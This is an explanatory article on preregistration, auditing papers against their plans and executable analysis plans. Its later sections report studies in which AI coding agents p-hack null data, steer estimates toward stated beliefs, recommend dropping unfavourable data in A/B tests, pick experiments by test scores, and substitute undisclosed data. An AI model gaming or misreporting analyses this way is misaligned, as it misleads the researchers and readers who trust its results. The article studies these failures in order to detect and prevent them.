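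Comparing a paper with its plan won't expose a researcher who wrote the plan after seeing the data, so the first thing to check is when the plan was registered. In Ofosu and Posner's sample, researchers registered 81% of the plans before data collection and 19% after it but before they had access to the data or began the analysis. Outsiders usually can't verify that researchers who registered after collection hadn't already seen the data. One warning sign is an oddly specific choice with no reason given, such as a prediction that a song will affect only women over 40.

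A researcher can also register several plans and report only the study or analysis that worked. Enough attempts will produce a false positive by chance, and the published paper would still match its plan exactly. Readers can find the unused plans only by searching the registry for the researcher's other entries. In a 2018 survey by Ofosu and Posner, 38% of researchers said they had consulted a registry at least once to see what other studies existed on a topic. Such a search can't find private plans, and a researcher who publishes several sealed plans can choose to open only the convenient one. When Ofosu and Posner asked researchers in their sample who had private plans to share them, 58% were willing.

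Researchers might also get around a plan by trying twenty specifications on pilot data and preregistering the one that gave the answer they wanted. If they then test it only on new participants, luck in the pilot does not carry over, and a true null hypothesis still has a 5% chance of producing a false positive. If they add the pilot participants to the final sample, some of that luck carries over and raises the chance of a false positive.

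However, testing new participants does not remove a systematic error. Suppose researchers pilot several questions about felt age, including "How much older did that song make you feel?" People will tend to give higher answers to this one whether or not the song changes how old they feel. That question would look like the most sensitive measure in the pilot, and a preregistered study that followed its plan would then confirm the "effect" every time. Reviewers can catch this only if the researchers report everything they tried in the pilot.

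In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher Mariusz Maziarz describes a related problem, which he calls "pre-hacking". He argues that experienced researchers know roughly how design choices affect results, and can preregister a design that is likely to produce something new and publishable. For example, they could compare a drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. Patients who feel side effects may believe they are taking the real drug and report feeling better, so the drug looks more effective against a sugar pill. Nothing in the plan or the paper would look wrong, so a reader would have to know the field well enough to ask why the team chose that comparison.

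### What happened to 5,057 planned hypotheses

*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, November 2026) traced 5,057 hypotheses from 317 trials that economists had entered in the American Economic Association's registry between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, results were publicly available for only 42% of the hypotheses.

Most of the missing results come from trials that did produce a paper. The team's presentation slides show that 256 of the 317 trials had produced one, and that these papers reported 52% of their planned hypotheses on average. These figures suggest that trials without a paper account for only about a third of the missing results. Authors who planned more hypotheses reported a smaller share of them. In trials with over ten hypotheses, 32% of the results were available, which implies about 50% for the rest. If one counts only results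 that appear unmodified in the main text and are not hard to find, the overall share falls from 42% to 20%.

Among the available results, 64% were null. In political science, Briggs and colleagues found that only 1.7% of papers reported nothing but null findings in their abstracts. Both figures can be right, because a trial that tested ten hypotheses and got six null results would usually still have a positive finding to put in its abstract.

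Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found little evidence that null results were more likely to go missing. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigned authors to different kinds of contact. A general appeal with a blank form had no significant effect on the share of results available. Sending authors a form already filled in with their own hypotheses, and the closest results the team could find, raised that share by about 6 percentage points. Also offering paid research help made no further difference. Of the results that became available, 68% were null, close to the share before the experiment.

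This last comparison is weaker than it looks. It covers 221 hypotheses from only 27 trials, and about three-quarters of those results were already public, but the team had either missed them at first or judged that they did not match the plan. The experiment therefore uncovered few results that authors had withheld. There is also weak evidence of selection in economics' five leading journals. Their papers reported 41% of planned hypotheses, and 51% of those results were null, compared with 56% and 66% in other journals. The difference may be due to chance, since the first group has only 31 trials, or the leading journals may publish trials of more effective treatments.

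When authors did explain why a hypothesis had no reported result, the reason in about half of cases was that the treatment had failed or never taken place, or that nobody had collected the data. In another 20%, they still had to do the analysis. They blamed low statistical power in 19%, though researchers may be more likely to notice low power when a result is null.

### Is preregistration worth the trouble?

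The psychologist Luke Conway thinks supporters of preregistration have oversold it. In his October 2026 essay, *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, he accepts that it can play a small, useful role in quality control but disagrees that it should be central to psychology. He argues that reformers exaggerated the replication crisis, without which preregistration would have little to fix, and that there is little evidence it does what it is meant to do. He thinks its supporters judge it by the wrong measures, rely on declarations about what scientists ought to do, and have created a stifling atmosphere. He particularly objects to critics who dismiss hundreds of older studies in favour of one failed preregistered replication.

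The audits partly support Conway's second point. If authors write vague plans and depart from precise ones, preregistration often fails to constrain them. But the comparison of 193 pairs, which he relied on in an earlier essay, is weaker evidence than he suggests. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, which should have given them more positive results, so the same rate of positive results in both groups could mean that preregistration removed some false positives. The comparison also counted only planned hypotheses for which the paper reported a result. Maziarz cites a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments fail to report all their hypotheses. If the unreported hypotheses mostly had null results, the preregistered studies would look more successful than they were.

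The case for advance plans also does not depend on a replication crisis. The 96% success rate that Scheel and colleagues found in standard reports is hard to explain without heavy selection. But Conway is right that the label alone should not make one study outweigh hundreds. A study's weight should depend on what its plan ruled out and whether the authors followed it.

Maziarz objects that even if every plan were perfect and every author followed it, the literature would fill up with careful studies that contradict each other. Journals reward novelty, so competing teams will preregister designs that differ from those already published, and small changes in design or analysis can change a result.

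That argument is a good reason not to expect preregistration to end contradictory findings, but a less convincing reason to think preregistration has little value. If two sound designs give different answers, readers learn that the effect depends on the design, which they would not learn if both teams had reached the same conclusion by p-hacking. Registered reports also weaken the motive, since the journal accepts the paper before anyone knows whether the result is novel. They don't remove it, because many journals let Stage 1 reviewers judge how interesting the question is.

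Defenders of preregistration, including Lakens as quoted by Maziarz, reply that it can't be tested fairly while plans are vague and deviations common. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues provide some evidence that detail matters. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, they studied test results from economics trials and concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can reduce p-hacking. But universities and journals have to decide about preregistration as people practise it, so supporters can't exclude poor plans indefinitely.

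A better reply is that plans make deviations visible. Ofosu and Posner could count dropped hypotheses only because researchers had written them down beforehand. But this helps only if someone compares the paper with its plan, and reviewers often don't. Only 39% of the plan users whom Ofosu and Posner surveyed said that a journal reviewer had ever mentioned their plan. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of 519 experimental economists, in which 70% said they checked plans at least some of the time when reviewing. That is more encouraging, but "some of the time" could mean rarely, and people may overstate how often they check.

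The same economists trusted a significant result more if it came from a preregistered test, and one of their main reasons for preregistering was to signal credibility. Readers who give this extra trust without opening the plan reward vague plans as much as exact ones. Registered reports address this by having Stage 2 reviewers compare the paper with its plan. It's still worth checking a registered report against its plan, since Clayson's sample included registered reports.

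### Checking a paper against its plan

A checker should start with the plan, and ideally list its hypotheses before reading the paper's results. Otherwise the checker may be tempted to read a loose hypothesis to match the paper's interpretation. The list needs one row per hypothesis, giving the outcome, comparison, sample size, exclusion rules, test and the result that would count as support. The checker should also note the registration date, any later versions of the plan, and other plans by the same authors on the same subject.

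The checker next finds the matching result for each row, including in appendices. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) uses three verdicts that work well for this: deviation, no deviation, and insufficient evidence. The third is important because a plan that doesn't mention outliers can't show whether the authors handled them as intended. The checker then works back from the paper's claims to the plan to find any hypotheses that the authors added later.

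Matching a study to its plan can be difficult because even careful coders can misread the plan, and authors can remember their intentions differently. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues interpreted economists' registered hypotheses and showed the economists the results. The economists agreed with 82% of the 620 interpretations on which they gave an opinion. It helps to send authors the list of hypotheses, as the coders understood them, and ask for corrections.

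Once the deviations are known, the main question is whether the results could have prompted them. Many changes made before anyone saw the data are less worrying than one made afterwards. The plan for the felt-age experiment called for 305 people per group and allowed the researchers to exclude only people whose sound failed. The table shows how a checker might treat some deviations from that plan.

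| Deviation | Could the results have prompted it? | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| The team replaced broken headphones before opening any answers | No | Accept it if the authors disclose it |
| The team stopped at 240 people per group because money ran out | Only if someone had looked at the answers | Ask who had access to the data and when |
| The authors excluded people who could not identify the track they heard | Yes, unless they made the decision before seeing the answers | Rerun the test with those people included |
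| The authors reported felt age alone, instead of felt age minus actual age | Yes | Ask for the planned outcome and treat the new one as exploratory |

If researchers switched outcomes after seeing the results for both, an honest explanation is welcome but doesn't restore the original error rate. A change can also be harmless even if it wasn't disclosed. Most of the economists surveyed by Imai and colleagues would let researchers deviate as much as they like, provided they document and justify it, which leaves readers to judge each deviation for themselves.

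The last step is to run the planned analysis on the authors' data, if they have shared it. Suppose the paper reports that the song group felt older by 0.21 standard deviations, after excluding people who could not identify their track. The checker puts those people back and gets 0.16. The plan required a difference above 0.19 to support the hypothesis, so the planned analysis is inconclusive. The paper's positive result should count as exploratory, because it depends on an unplanned exclusion that the authors may have chosen because it helped. If the planned analysis had also given 0.21, the deviation would hardly matter.

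Authors can do much of this work themselves. Imai and colleagues preregistered their own survey and published a table showing where the result for each planned hypothesis appears.

### Using AI for the audit

The main obstacle to checking has been the labour, and AI can now do much of it. RegCheck is a free tool that compares a paper with its plan on items the user chooses, such as the primary outcome or the exclusion rules. The software finds the most relevant passages in both documents, and a language model assigns each item one of the three verdicts, with quotations the user can click on to verify.

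Cummins and colleagues give an invented diabetes trial as an example. The plan excludes patients whose kidney function is below 30 on a standard scale, but the paper puts the limit at 45. The registered outcome is the change in blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients who reached a target. The trial recruited 212 people instead of the planned 300. The tool would flag all three as deviations, and an expert would then decide which matter. Slow recruitment may be innocent, but the researchers could easily have switched the outcome in response to the results.

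Cummins and colleagues advise against pasting a study's plan and paper into a chatbot. Small differences in wording or formatting can change a model's answers, and a mistake on one item can affect its answer on the next, so RegCheck assesses each item separately by default. It can also run entirely on a local computer, because reviewers have to keep manuscripts confidential. They are still evaluating the tool's accuracy. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) also addresses this use of AI.

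AI checkers have had encouraging results on a related task, finding errors in policy evaluation papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), the share of errors found by the best models rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026, and the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. The test covered errors in general, not departures from a plan, and a high detection rate doesn't show how often a checker raises false alarms.

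AI can also help rerun analyses. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles, using the articles' published data and code. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy need not affect an article's conclusions. Such a rerun checks whether the published code produces the published numbers. To audit a paper against its plan, the AI would also have to write and run the planned analysis, which a vague plan would not fully specify.

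An AI tool can search a public registry for suspiciously similar plans by the same team, but it can't find private plans, deleted analyses, or anything the authors never recorded. It also can't tell from the documents alone whether the authors had seen the data when they changed their plan.

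## How AI agents search for and select results

AI can do research as well as check a researcher's paper against its plan. An AI agent is a language model that can run code, read the output and decide what to do next, so it can take a dataset and a question and return a finished analysis. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, including 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. In an automated research pipeline, agents propose, run and write up whole studies with little human direction. One such pipeline, Project APE, had produced 651 papers when a blogger checked them for p-hacking, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026).

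Agents can try a hundred specifications in the time a person needs to try a few, but their logs show how they selected results, which human researchers rarely record. Experiments with agents therefore give a good idea of what a binding plan for automated research would have to prevent.

### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which were measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked AI agents for a compelling, defensible finding to motivate the next study, and let them choose the outcome, the date, the sample and the details of the regression. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four agents tested was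 98%.

By the formula for repeated attempts, 18 independent tests (one for each outcome and date) would give at least one false positive 60% of the time. An agent that ran only these obvious comparisons and reported the best one would therefore have a false-positive rate near the bottom of the observed range. Reaching 88% would take 41 independent tests, and 98% would take 76, so some of the agents probably searched through subgroups and alternative models too.

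The prompt encouraged this behaviour, and a person given the same instructions might well have done the same. The mistake is to report an ordinary p-value for a result that was chosen for its p-value. Some agents corrected for the number of tests, but this did not restore the error rate because they decided which tests to count after looking at the data. For example, an agent that looks at 18 outcomes, focuses on the three most promising and corrects for three tests has not accounted for the other 15.

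Since an agent is a program, researchers can rerun it to measure how much its choice of analysis depends on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues draw random subsamples of the data, sort them by whether the reported analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally, and run a fresh copy of the agent on each one. If the agent picks that analysis more often when it looks that significant, they raise the p-value in proportion. On a dataset about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A correction of that size would turn a p-value of 0.03 into about 0.07. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification.

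In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. But in the trials with agents, it required at least 240 reruns for each result. It also assumes that nobody rewrites the prompt after seeing the data, so it would not work if a researcher tried ten prompts and kept the best answer.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Agents may also select results when nobody asks for a striking finding. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, chose four questions on which researchers disagree:

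- Does immigration make people more or less willing to support welfare programmes?
- Is coffee good or bad for health?
- Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?
- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influence body mass?

The researchers wrote two short statements of opposing belief for each of four questions and ran 20 agents with each statement, 160 in all. The agents otherwise had the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), the same data and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No prompt asked for a particular answer. Each agent fitted 10 specifications in each of 10 rounds, using a record of its earlier results as a guide. It then picked one of the 100 specifications as its main finding.

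On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned toward their stated beliefs. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey. The gap between the average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% of the gap between human teams with those views. In statistical significance, the agents' gap was almost nine times the human gap.

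Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. The gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not disappear. A belief stated in one paragraph was enough to produce opposite conclusions even when the data contained no real link.

According to the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened over the following rounds, as each agent used what it had found to decide what to try next, and widened again when the agents chose their main findings. In one case, two agents got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple regression and responded in different ways, either of which would look reasonable in a paper. The anti-immigration agent treated the estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed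 it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%) as free of major errors. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40, and at least two out of three reviewers passed 31 of them (78%), though they often disagreed. All the reviewers saw a summary of the specification that the agent reported and nothing about the other 99, so they could not detect selection. Miao and colleagues propose detecting it with the m-value, a statistic that shows where a reported result falls among the results of the defensible analyses that an agent could have reported.

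Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Someone who wanted a particular answer could run ten complete analyses for less than $17 and discard nine of them.

### When someone asks for a particular result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, using data from four papers with null or near-null results. The agents mostly resisted open pressure to p-hack their way to significance, but one reframing of the request led them to produce inflated estimates.

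*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a similar case outside the laboratory, involving an agent that helps with A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product). The people running the tests wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The agent's operators now audit completed sessions for exclusions added after the fact and searches across metrics or time periods.

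Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, separated the effect of a belief from the effect of an instruction. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and fixed in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate. The five prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. However, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the most confirmation-seeking prompt than with the most sceptical one.

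An AI auditor read the full record of every run and passed 67%. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with sceptical, neutral or favourable prompts, and 53% to 57% of those with the two confirmation-seeking prompts. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. An auditor with access to the logs can therefore catch a good deal of crude searching, but some steered analyses contain no errors.

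### Why two immigration experiments disagree

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same international survey as Miao and colleagues but reached a different conclusion about the effect of beliefs. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each under two prompts, one neutral and one stating the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The stated belief changed which countries and control variables the agents used, but their average estimates hardly changed. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs with the belief and 2 of 20 with the neutral prompt. Codex did so in 4 runs with the belief and 3 with the neutral prompt. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

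A third prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then judged the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates again changed little. Codex did so in only 25%, up from 15%.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why beliefs mattered in one and not in the other.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
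|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | Pro-immigration against anti-immigration | Anti-immigration against no stated belief |
| Specifications per run | 100, in 10 rounds | As many as the agent chose: on average 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex (neutral prompt) |
| Estimate compared | The one the agent chose as its main finding | The average of all the estimates in the run |
| Models in the main experiment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

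The third row probably matters most. An average over every estimate in a run can't show which one the agent would have picked as its main result, and that choice was one of the two steps that beliefs affected in the earlier experiment. Opposing beliefs also create a larger contrast than one belief and a neutral prompt, and ten compulsory rounds give an agent more chances to drift. Alizadeh and colleagues also had their agents write a plan first, though Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many specifications as it had planned. The choice of model is a weaker explanation, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they repeated the immigration experiment with Codex and GPT-5.4.

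Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias in their setting is in interpretation, not estimation. This is true of the averages, but an agent that runs 53 specifications has little need to bias its estimates. Under the neutral prompt, about 19% of Claude Code's estimates, or roughly ten per run, were already negative and statistically significant. When the prompt asked for results that fitted the hypothesis, the agent could have emphasised estimates like these.

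They trace the change in Claude Code's verdicts to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated what would count as support for the hypothesis, but only 8 did under the confirmatory prompt. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule ended in a verdict of support. But having three fewer rules can't account for 16 more verdicts of support. Their figures imply that at least 6 of the 8 confirmatory runs with a rule also ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. Strict rules, which required a set number of outcomes to agree, were also rarer under the confirmatory prompt, and only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. A decision rule seems to offer little protection if the agent writes it after learning which answer the user wants and then applies it to its own results.

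Better models may not solve the problem. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested 14 models on simulated data about hospital mergers and prices, where they knew the true effect. The most accurate models under neutral conditions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when the prompt hinted at a desired result. Gunsilius and colleagues find that the latest models appear to resist steering by stated beliefs, so some of these results may already be out of date. But even without a stated belief, their agents reported significant effects in more than half of the datasets that contained none.

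### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Selection takes a different form in machine learning, where researchers usually report how well a method performs instead of a p-value. They train a model on one part of the data, use a second part (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keep a third part (the test set) for a final measurement. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, luck inflates that score, much as it exaggerates the evidence when researchers report the lowest of many p-values.

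In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source automated research pipelines, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this and three other faults. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not rely on published results they had already seen.

One fault was choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported only the more flattering measure of performance. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a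 subset or with data they had generated, without disclosing this in the paper. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where deliberate labelling errors should have limited it to 70% or 80%.

Luo and colleagues tested for selection after the fact by giving each system sets of five completed experiments, ranked in the same order from best to worst on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left the others unchanged, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

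| Share of 200 trials in which the system chose | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent Laboratory** | | |
| The experiment with the best training and validation scores | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| The experiment with the worst | 1% | 10% |
| **The AI Scientist v2** | | |
| The experiment with the best training and validation scores | 82% | 31.5% |
| The experiment with the worst | 0% | 49% |

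The designers of both systems gave the component that picks the most promising experiment access to the test scores, so selection was part of the normal workflow even though nobody had asked either system for a favourable result.

A reader of the finished paper would have little chance of noticing. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor judge research projects, half of which contained one of the four faults. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance. It was right 74% of the time when also given the logs and code, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash. A current model would probably do better with the logs, but no model can find an omitted experiment from the paper alone.

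### Where a plan has to bind

An agent can introduce selection while it searches, when it chooses what to report, and when it words the verdict. Suppose an agent analyses the data from the felt-age experiment and finds a disappointing difference between the two groups. It might adjust for father's age, then drop the oldest participants, then analyse felt age alone. To prevent this, the plan has to fix the specification before the agent sees any outcomes. A promise to report everything would not be enough, because the results would already have influenced what the agent tried.

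The plan also has to be detailed. Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance but left the agents free to choose the sample, the controls and the model, and they still found similar gaps between opposing agents. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented specification and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's. This test covered only one specification, but it suggests that a full description can leave an agent little room to steer the result.

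Even when the plan fixes the list of analyses, an agent can still choose which ones to report. If the plan for the felt-age experiment allowed 20 specifications, an agent could run them all and write up only the best. The plan therefore has to name the main analysis and require the agent to report the results of the others. It also has to cover repeated runs, since a researcher can start the same agent ten times, or try ten different models, and submit one paper. In a machine learning pipeline, it has to keep test scores hidden from whatever component chooses between experiments.

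An agent can run exactly the planned test, report the right number, and still give the wrong verdict. If the song group feels older by 0.16 standard deviations, which the plan classes as inconclusive, the agent might still write that the results support the hypothesis. As in a registered report, the plan has to assign a verdict to each possible result in advance, but someone other than the agent, or a separate program, has to apply those verdicts.

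## Writing a plan that software can execute and enforce

An executable analysis plan consists of code and data files instead of prose, so that software can run the study and check it against the plan. Where a prose plan is vague, an AI agent has to interpret it and may depart from what was intended. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research pipeline, lists typical departures: adding experiments nobody requested, changing the criteria for success, or declaring success on incomplete results. FARS has a second agent check that the detailed plan matches the original proposal, but that agent has to interpret prose too.

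### Hypotheses and analyses as code

Lakens and DeBruine (2021), in *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigor by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine-Readable*, proposed specifying a hypothesis test so exactly that a computer can decide whether the data support the prediction. Their example is an experiment DeBruine published in 2002 on whether people are more generous towards someone who looks like them. Participants played a game for money with partners shown in photographs, some of which were blended with the participant's own face. Participants trusted the partners who resembled them more often, but did not repay those partners' trust more often. The 2002 article treated this as support for the prediction, although it did not say whether an effect on only one of the two outcomes would be enough.

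In the machine-readable version, each criterion specifies an analysis, a number from its output and a comparison, such as "the lower end of the confidence interval for trust is above 0". A logical formula then combines the criteria. The prediction is supported if either trust or repayment meets its criteria, contradicted if the data rule out a meaningful effect on both, and otherwise inconclusive. The author has to choose "either" before seeing the results, though a computer can't judge whether that choice was right.

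Peikert, van Lissa and Brandmaier (2021), in *Reproducible Research in R*, extended the idea to the whole analysis and called it "preregistration as code". Researchers write one function to simulate data of the expected form, a second to analyse the data and a third to turn the output into a results section. They test the functions together on simulated data, archive them with a date and later substitute the real data. The simulations expose bugs and show how often the plan would detect an effect of a given size. The code also settles details that authors rarely mention. For example, the programming language R has two standard ways to run a Mann–Whitney test (a comparison based on ranks), and only one assumes that both groups vary equally.

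When Peikert and colleagues tried this on a comparison of women's and men's personality scores, they had to change the registered code after opening the data, because they hadn't known how the file recorded gender and the questionnaire answers. Anyone can compare the two versions line by line. Such changes are usually harmless, but a line that recodes answers can alter a result. Researchers who already hold the data can avoid most of these changes by writing the code on a copy with each column shuffled separately, which keeps the format but removes the real relationships between variables.

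### A template for experiments on AI agents

Some researchers now study AI models much as psychologists study people, by giving them tasks and recording their answers. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that these experiments need their own preregistration template because they involve many extra choices, including which model to use, how to word the prompt and what to do when a model refuses to answer.

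Vaccaro used anchoring, people's tendency to let an arbitrary number they have just seen influence an estimate, to illustrate the problem. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts (general instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. Results were scored on an index where 0 means no effect and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. They ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported "consistent evidence" either of human-like anchoring or of its absence.

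Some of this spread may come from real differences between models, or between questions, in how much anchors shift the answers, rather than from error. If so, the specifications measure different things. But a reader who sees only one of the 2,430 results can't tell how typical it is.

In the template, researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the limits on output and retries, and the rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. If another model will score the answers, they must also specify that model and its prompt. They report how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot, and confirm that data collection has not begun. To claim that a result holds across models, they must list the models beforehand and report the results for all of them. Researchers could likewise list and report all 2,430 specifications, if the plan also fixed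 how to combine them.

According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues object that preregistration brings little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can search through specifications without leaving a trace. Vaccaro is right about the danger, but the template only partly addresses it, because someone who has already run 50 prompts can report having tried two.

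### The fields of an executable plan

Suppose a pipeline has to test whether a new training method, B, produces a more accurate image classifier than the usual method, A. The table shows how to turn a typical prose plan into fields that software can read. A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, so editing the file changes the code.

| Field | Prose plan | Executable plan |
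|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | B works better than A | Mean test accuracy under B minus mean test accuracy under A is more than 1.0 percentage point |
| Data | A standard image dataset | A named release, the fingerprint of each file, and a fixed split into training, validation and test sets |
| Code | Our training script | One saved version of the training, testing and verdict scripts, with all the software they need |
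| Model | A small classifier | The file that defines the network; for a commercial model, the dated version |
| Prompts and settings | Standard settings | Every setting for each method, the tuning procedure, and the full text of any prompts |
| Exclusions and failed runs | Drop failed runs | After a hardware failure, rerun once with the same seed, then record as missing; if training itself breaks down, keep the score |
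| Seeds | Several | 1 to 10 for each method |
| Stopping rule | Train until accuracy levels off | 50 passes through the training data; no verdict until all 20 runs have finished or count as missing |
| Compute budget | Whatever is available | 200 GPU-hours, enough for 20 runs of 8 hours and 5 reruns |
| Test | A statistical comparison | 95% confidence interval for the difference in means, by Welch's method |
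| Verdict | See whether B wins | Supported if the whole interval is above 1.0, contradicted if it is all below 1.0, otherwise inconclusive; also inconclusive if either method has fewer than 8 scores |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the network's initial values and the order of the training images. Runs with different seeds show how much a method's accuracy varies by chance.

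The saved code has to include the script that produces the verdict. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), the researchers recorded a decision rule in prose two days before their run, but their script applied a different one. They corrected the script 42 seconds after it produced the verdict. Both rules happened to give the same answer, but if the prose rule had been vaguer, nobody could have said which rule was registered.

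The plan should also preserve the surrounding software, since saved code often stops working. Peikert and colleagues cite a check of 62 registered reports in which the checkers could run only 31 of the analysis scripts without error and reproduced the results of only 21 papers. A container, which packages the code with the operating system and programs it needs, prevents many of these failures.

Commercial models restrict which settings a plan can fix. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested economic predictions on groups of AI agents that bet against each other. The provider would not accept a temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, so the experiment used the provider's default. In such cases the plan should record that the setting is at its default, along with the date, because the provider may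 change the default.

A budget also prevents a hidden form of optional stopping, in which an agent with spare money keeps adding seeds until B comes out ahead. Qian's software added up the cost of each call and would have stopped before the total passed $160. The whole experiment cost $138.76.

### One comparison, three verdicts

To apply the test in the table, the software calculates the difference between the two mean accuracies and adds a margin on either side:

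difference ± t × √(s_A²/10 + s_B²/10)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each method's accuracy across the ten seeds, and t comes from a statistical table. If both standard deviations are 0.8 points, t is 2.10 and the margin is 0.75 points.

| B's observed advantage | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 points | 1.35 to 2.85 | Supported |
| 0.1 points | −0.65 to 0.85 | Contradicted |
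| 1.3 points | 0.55 to 2.05 | Inconclusive |

An agent would be most likely to misreport the last result. The interval excludes zero, so B is significantly better than A by the usual standard, and the estimated advantage of 1.3 exceeds the required 1.0. But the data are compatible with an advantage of only 0.6. The plan can prevent overstatement by supplying a sentence for each verdict, here "B was more accurate than A, but the study could not establish an advantage of more than 1 point". Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, fixed the permitted claims this way before an experiment on how language models turn psychological theories into code.

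The researchers should check before the first run whether ten seeds are enough. With the same standard deviations, the verdict would be "supported" about 75% of the time if B's true advantage were 2 points, and "contradicted" about 75% of the time if B had no advantage. Fifteen seeds per method would raise both figures to about 90%. If the true advantage were exactly 1 point, 95% of studies would be inconclusive with any number of seeds.

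Some plans distinguish an imprecise answer from a test that could not be run. In a study of a language model's internal geometry, *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) used the same three-way comparison of an interval with a threshold, but added the verdict "undefined" for comparisons without suitable matching data. One of the three hypotheses received that verdict. Qian's plan had a "cannot answer" verdict, which applied if fewer than six of nine conditions fell within the range a theory was meant to cover. None did, so Qian could not report the theory as refuted. In the training example, the software should also record whether an inconclusive verdict came from a wide interval or from missing runs, because more seeds would help only if the interval was too wide.

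### Software that blocks or checks each run

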